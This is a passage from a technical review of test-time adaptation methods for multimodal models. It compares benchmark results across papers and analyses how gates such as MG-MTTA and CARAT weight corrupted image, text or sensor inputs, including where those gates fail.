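| AdaPGC | Joint-layer attention, encoder normalisation | 66.7% | 73.3% | 57.7% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 48.1% |

AdaPGC leads or ties in every column. The methods that change the encoders generally do better than READ on corrupted inputs. ABPEM is an exception, since it does not change the encoders and still beats TSA in all four corruption columns.

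The corruption columns combine results from more than one experiment. For each type of video corruption, the SuMi and BriMPR figures match those in their original papers. Those papers started from unadapted baselines of 60.2% and 60.5% on Kinetics50-C, whereas the table's baseline of 59.9% comes from Yang and colleagues. Mixing these sources exaggerates some differences between methods. SuMi leads READ by 1.4 points in the table but by only 0.4 in its own paper, where READ scored 63.5%. BriMPR's lead over READ falls from 3.4 points to 2.5 when both figures come from Li and Feng.

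| Source of the result | Unadapted | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABPEM, original | 59.9% | 65.0% | 5.1 |
| ABPEM, re-run by Li and Feng | 60.5% | 64.1% | 3.6 |
| SuMi | 60.2% | 63.9% | 3.7 |
| BriMPR | 60.5% | 65.9% | 5.4 |
| AdaPGC | 60.6% | 66.7% | 6.1 |

On Kinetics50-C video, AdaPGC's gain over its paper's baseline is about 0.7 points larger than BriMPR's gain over its own. A difference that small could depend on batch size. Li and Feng used batches of 64, Li and colleagues used 16, and *Smoothing the Shift* used 16 on Kinetics50-C and 64 on VGGSound-C. Smaller batches allow more updates for the same clips but give noisier statistics. AdaPGC did worse with batches of 32 or 64 than with 16.

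Re-runs can vary far more than this. With corrupted audio on VGGSound-C, READ scored 32.4% in Li and Feng's runs but 22.4% in *Smoothing the Shift*, below the unadapted model's 25.0%. SuMi's own paper reports an increase from 9.4% to 18.4% on VGGSound-C when both modalities were corrupted, while Li and Feng found an increase from 9.5% to only 9.7%. These differences are larger than the gaps between most of the methods in the table.

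The missing-data results are just as hard to compare across papers. On Kinetics50 without video, the unadapted model scored 27.9% in *Smoothing the Shift*, whereas Li and colleagues' results imply about 47%. Without audio, the corresponding scores are 44.5% and about 67%. The papers probably handle a missing input differently, for example by filling it with zeros or by running only the available modality. Changing how the model handles a missing input could therefore affect accuracy much more than adaptation, which adds about a percentage point.

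All the results in the main table use CAV-MAE, whose deep separate encoders suit this kind of repair. In PaliGemma, such methods could repair the image encoder, but they couldn't repair damaged text the same way, because PaliGemma has no separate text encoder.

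## Weighting modalities with a small gate

A small trainable module, called a gate, can change how much each modality contributes while leaving both encoders unchanged. This takes less compute than repairing an encoder. The simplest gate produces one weight per modality, and the weights sum to one. The main difficulty is choosing the weights without labels.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Suppose a model has to choose between two classes. Its image branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and its damaged text branch gives it 0.1.

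| Weighting | Probability of the correct class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.647 |
| Text only | 0.10 | 0.325 |

Entropy is lowest when the gate ignores the image, so the entropy loss from *Tent* favours the text, which is the wrong branch here. Entropy peaks when the text has 20% of the weight, so gradient descent would move a gate that started above 20% towards the text and one that started below it towards the image. Entropy minimisation strengthens whichever class is already ahead, and with equal weights the wrong class is ahead.

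Setting the weights directly from confidence has the same flaw. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) weights each modality by 1 − H/log C, where H is the entropy of its prediction and C is the number of classes. In the example, the image gets a weight of 0.03 and the text gets 0.53, about 18 times as much. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), confidence-weighted fusion works only if the confidences are reasonably calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Damage to one modality can easily make the confidences miscalibrated.

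A model can also learn the weights from its ordinary training labels. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, for a model that detects an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and laboratory tests. Each modality supplies an estimate with a precision (the inverse of its variance), and a learned weight between 0 and 1 multiplies that precision. When they replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, the laboratory weight fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. When they added noise to the ECG, its weight fell from 0.45 to 0.36 at moderate strength but rose to 0.51 at severe strength. Going by the average precisions, the ECG's share of the fused estimate would rise from about 7% to 12% under severe noise. The training data contained none of these corruptions, so the model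 was never trained to recognize them.

In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add noise of known strength during training and train a small network to predict that strength. On CREMA-D, an emotion dataset, an older uncertainty measure barely changed with mild visual noise and still gave heavily corrupted video considerable weight. With their estimator, the video's weight fell smoothly towards zero as the noise increased. When half of the samples had Gaussian noise, accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 60.3% for the best earlier method. The gain was similar with salt noise, which the estimator was not trained on.

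Part of that gain comes from a second correction. Wei and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they dropped each modality, and found that the network relied on audio four times as much as on video. To compensate, they gave clean video four times the weight of clean audio. This makes the two equally influential, which is the right goal only if they are equally useful. It is doubtful that they are on CREMA-D, where Ni and colleagues found audio alone much more accurate than video alone. Still, removing the correction lowered accuracy to 64.1%.

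### MG-MTTA: a gate with a running reference

*Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* introduces MG-MTTA, which adapts a gate during use. It combines the class scores of the two branches before the final softmax:

**h = α·h_image + (1 − α)·h_text**

The small module that produces α is the only part that changes, with about 41,000 parameters.

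In the example, the image favours the correct class by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the text favours the other class by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The text reverses the ranking once its weight exceeds 0.41/(0.41 + 2.20), or 16%. The paper derives a general formula for this threshold, which depends on how strongly each branch favours its own class.

To judge the branches, MG-MTTA keeps a running reference for each one. From every batch it averages the branch's confident predictions, those with a top probability of at least 0.7. The new reference is 90% old reference and 10% new average. A branch's deviation on a given input is

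**ρ = Σₖ |p₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎|**

where p₍ₖ₎ and r₍ₖ₎ are the k-th largest probabilities in the prediction and the reference. AdaPGC, by contrast, compares each modality with the fused prediction.

MG-MTTA averages the confident predictions before sorting, so if half of them favour one class and half the other, the reference is 50–50 even though every prediction was confident. The image deviates from this reference by 0.2 and the text by 0.8. MG-MTTA would rightly treat the text as less reliable, but only because the text is more confident. It would also treat a branch as reliable if damage had made that branch uncertain.

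The paper's diagnostics are more encouraging than this example. As the text got worse, its deviation rose from 1.154 to 1.617, while the image's stayed near 1.138. Text predictions that the measure rated more reliable were wrong 73% of the time, against 97% for the rest. For images the figures were 36% and 99%. The measure is therefore useful for ranking predictions, but even the text predictions it rated more reliable were usually wrong.

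### Conflict and the combined loss

MG-MTTA also measures how much the branches disagree:

**κ = JS + λ·R**

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, and R is the fraction of class pairs that the branches rank in opposite orders. In the example, JS is 0.15, and R is 1 because the only pair is reversed. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and a swap between the top two classes counts no more toward R than a swap between two very unlikely ones.

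The conflict term strengthens whichever preference the deviations have already set. With every constant equal to 1, the deviations alone give target weights of 65% for the image and 35% for the text. The text is still above its 16% threshold, so the prediction stays wrong. Adding the conflict term moves the target weights to 95% and 5%, and the prediction becomes correct. If the deviations had favored the wrong modality, the conflict term would have strengthened that preference just as much.

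The loss for a batch has three parts:

**L = mean entropy + λ₁·KL(gate ‖ target) − λ₂·(entropy of the average prediction)**

The KL term penalises gate weights that differ from the target, and the last term penalises assigning every input to the same class. With λ₁ = 1 and the last term left out, the loss in the example is 3.28 when the model relies on the text alone and 0.68 when the gate matches the target. If the target is right, entropy no longer determines which modality the model relies on.

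### When lower entropy is safe

The theory behind the method uses majorization, a way of saying that one probability distribution is more concentrated than another. The first majorizes the second if its largest value is at least as large as the second's, its two largest values have at least as large a sum, and so on. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) majorizes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Neither (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) nor (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) majorizes the other, because the first has the larger top value but the smaller top-two sum. A distribution that majorizes another never has higher entropy.

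The paper models damage as mixing, which moves probability between classes and leaves the prediction flatter or, at most, reshuffled. Adaptation should then undo the mixing. This model fits poorly when damage has made a branch overconfident, because mixing can't sharpen a prediction. The method is meant to fix overconfident branches, but the model has to account for them with a residual term.

The main theorem lists three conditions under which adaptation lowers entropy (or leaves it unchanged) and keeps the top class that clean inputs would have produced:

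- The adapted prediction majorizes the one before adaptation.
- It ranks the clean top class above the clean runner-up.
- Every class probability is within γ/2 of its clean value, where γ is the clean lead of the top class over the runner-up.

If the clean probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then γ is 0.3 and each probability must move by less than 0.15. The top class therefore stays above 0.45 and the others stay below it. Since the last condition already keeps the top class first, the middle one is redundant. Majorization guarantees only the entropy result. As the paper notes, nobody can check the conditions during use, because they refer to clean predictions. The theorem describes what could go wrong but does not show that the deviation and conflict measures prevent it.

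### What the tests show

The tests used CLIP to classify images, with a written prompt for each class. The text corruptions changed the wording, context and tokenisation of the prompts without changing the classes. In the table, "strongest" means a more severe text corruption that the paper reports separately. SAR (a relative of Tent) and BATCLIP (which adapts CLIP's image and text representations) are earlier methods.

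| Method | Images corrupted | Text corrupted | Both | Text, strongest | Both, strongest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 25.5% | 58.0% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 9.7% |
| Entropy only | 26.4% | 55.4% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| Entropy and varied classes | 26.3% | 55.4% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 9.4% |
| MG-MTTA | 26.3% | 66.5% | 26.3% | 65.9% | 26.1% |
| SAR | 29.7% | 56.8% | 25.6% | – | – |
| BATCLIP | 30.7% | 60.6% | 29.3% | – | – |

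The two entropy baselines train the same gate parameters, so the large gains on damaged text must come from the gate's target weights. But MG-MTTA scores about 66% whenever the images are clean and about 26% whenever they are corrupted, regardless of the text's condition. A gate that had learned to rely on the image branch would produce this pattern. The comparison doesn't test this explanation against the image branch alone or a fixed weight that favours it. In *SnapBench*, a single fixed weight did almost as well as weights chosen for each query. With only the images corrupted, MG-MTTA did no better than plain entropy minimisation. The text branch is little help in that case, because a list of class prompts carries no information about a particular photograph.

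The ablation also does not show which signal matters, because no experiment removes the deviation or the conflict measure separately. In another test stream, with three levels of text damage, MG-MTTA gained only 0.5, 2.9 and 0.55 points.

The MG-MTTA paper also counts predictions that are wrong and more confident than before adaptation. Under text corruption, these fell from 46.5% of all predictions with entropy alone to 28.2% with the gate. Total errors fell from 56.0% to 34.5%. The gate therefore prevented many errors, but the share of errors that had gained confidence barely changed, from 83% to 82%.

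### CARAT: learning reliance before deployment

CARAT, a method for wearable sensors by Mohapatra and colleagues, separately checks whether a sensor's signal looks abnormal and how much the network depends on that sensor. It determines the dependence in advance, during training. The method avoids comparing predictions because the sensors measure different things, so an accelerometer and a skin thermometer can disagree when both are working.

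1. During training, CARAT hides some sensors from the network. It hides a sensor more often if the gradients at that sensor's input layer are larger. The final hiding rate becomes the sensor's reliance score.
2. During use, a detector compares each signal's reconstruction error and frequency spectrum with clean training data, and flags unusual signals.
3. CARAT adds up the reliance scores of the unflagged sensors. If they make up at least 80% of the total, it removes the flagged sensors. Otherwise it keeps them but multiplies their features by a trainable number between 0 and 1.
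4. It updates those multipliers and the normalisation layers by minimising entropy, with extra weight on samples that have no flagged sensor.

For example, the reliance scores for the network ShaSpec on the DaliaHAR dataset are 0.80 for each of two accelerometers, 0.71 for skin conductance, 0.47 for blood volume pulse and 0.17 for skin temperature, which total 2.95. If the skin temperature sensor is flagged, the other sensors account for 94% of the total reliance, and CARAT drops it. If the wrist accelerometer is flagged, the others account for 73%, and CARAT turns it down instead. Entropy can still set a multiplier badly, but it cannot turn down a sensor that the detector hasn't flagged.

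The reliance score is only a proxy. It correctly fell to 0.01 or less for sensors that the researchers had replaced with white noise during training. But making the thermometer's input layer eight times as wide raised the thermometer's share of the gradients from 9.8% to 14.6% without improving accuracy. The detector also flags 5% of clean training signals by design, so with ten independent sensors, about 40% of clean samples would have at least one false alarm.

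Mohapatra and colleagues tested CARAT on the same datasets and networks as READ.

| Dataset | Task | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| DSADS | 19 activities | Five motion sensors on the torso and limbs |
| PAMAP2 | 12 activities | Three motion sensors and a heart-rate monitor |
| DaliaHAR | 7 activities | Five wrist and chest signals |
| WESAD | 3 stress-related states | Ten wrist and chest signals |

They applied five corruptions to various groups of sensors: readings set to zero, segments replaced by artificial waves, clipped and compressed signals, weakened high frequencies, and noise that grew over time. CARAT had the highest average F1 score, 1.58 points above EATA, the best of the eight other methods. Nearly all of that lead came from one of the three networks, ShaSpec, where it averaged 4.39 points, compared with 0.15 and 0.19 on the other two.

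The ablations, which use ShaSpec on DaliaHAR, are less favourable to learned reliance than the headline result. The last column averages results over 50 combinations of sensors and corruptions.

| Version | Wrist accelerometer corrupted | Skin thermometer corrupted | All wrist sensors corrupted | All 50 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARAT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Always remove flagged sensors | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
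| Always turn them down | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Reliance order reversed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Random reliance scores | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| No detector | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Removing a damaged sensor is clearly risky. Over the 50 conditions, always turning flagged sensors down and using random reliance scores each did as well as CARAT, though the learned scores beat random ones by two or three points in the three named cases. How the networks were trained probably matters more. When 40% of the inputs were missing, hiding sensors at unequal rates during training raised F1 by 14.5 points over each network's usual training, averaged over all datasets and networks. Every adaptation method in the main comparison started from networks trained this way.

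### Where gates fail

A gate can help only if some of its inputs are still reliable. On DSADS with the MAESTRO network, corrupting the torso and both leg sensors left the unadapted model with an average F1 of 0.51, and CARAT raised it to 0.58. With all five sensors corrupted, the F1 was 0.34 with or without CARAT. Reducing every sensor's weight by a similar amount leaves their balance unchanged. Likewise, MG-MTTA's result of 26% with both modalities corrupted shows that it removed the harm done by the text but none of the harm done by the image.

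A reference that follows the data can drift instead. If a camera stays fogged, MG-MTTA's reference gradually fills with predictions made from foggy images. After seven batches, or 448 images, less than half of the original reference remains, and the damaged branch starts to look normal. The confidence filter slows this drift only if the damaged branch makes low-confidence predictions. The tests could not reveal much of the drift because they reset the model before each condition.

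A fixed reference avoids that. CARAT's reliance scores never change during use, and *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (2026) compares test inputs with anchors made from the training data. But a fixed reference can become outdated, as Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge, for instance if people start wearing a sensor differently. Another option is to monitor for drift and reset. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) did this for image classifiers on streams of a million images, using changes in the predictions to detect drift, and gained two to three points over an earlier reset method. Drift is not always harmful over shorter periods. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), three methods ran for 256 batches of changing corruptions without a decline. That test used small images in ten classes and a single modality, so it is weak evidence about a gate whose reference is drifting.

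A gate with one weight per modality cannot separate the damaged parts of a modality from the clean parts. If a thumb covers a quarter of a camera lens, a quarter of the image's tokens come from covered patches, and lowering the image's weight reduces the influence of the clear patches just as much. Finer weights can help. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) lets the weights vary over time. When noise began 0.6 seconds into a sound's waveform, its model, which had been trained with injected noise, shifted weight to a clean spectrogram of the same sound. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) uses evidence from individual feature channels. Its average gate response to text fell when noise replaced 30% of the text positions, but the average doesn't show whether the response fell more at the noisy positions than at the clean ones.

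Finer control does not help when too little is left in every modality. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) removed individual positions from text, sound and video. Its fusion rule, which depends on how much of the text is visible, raised F1 by 2.4 points in the main test but lowered it by 1.4 when all three modalities lost 60% of their positions. The masking came after the text encoder had spread each word's content to its neighbours, so removing words before encoding would probably reduce performance more.
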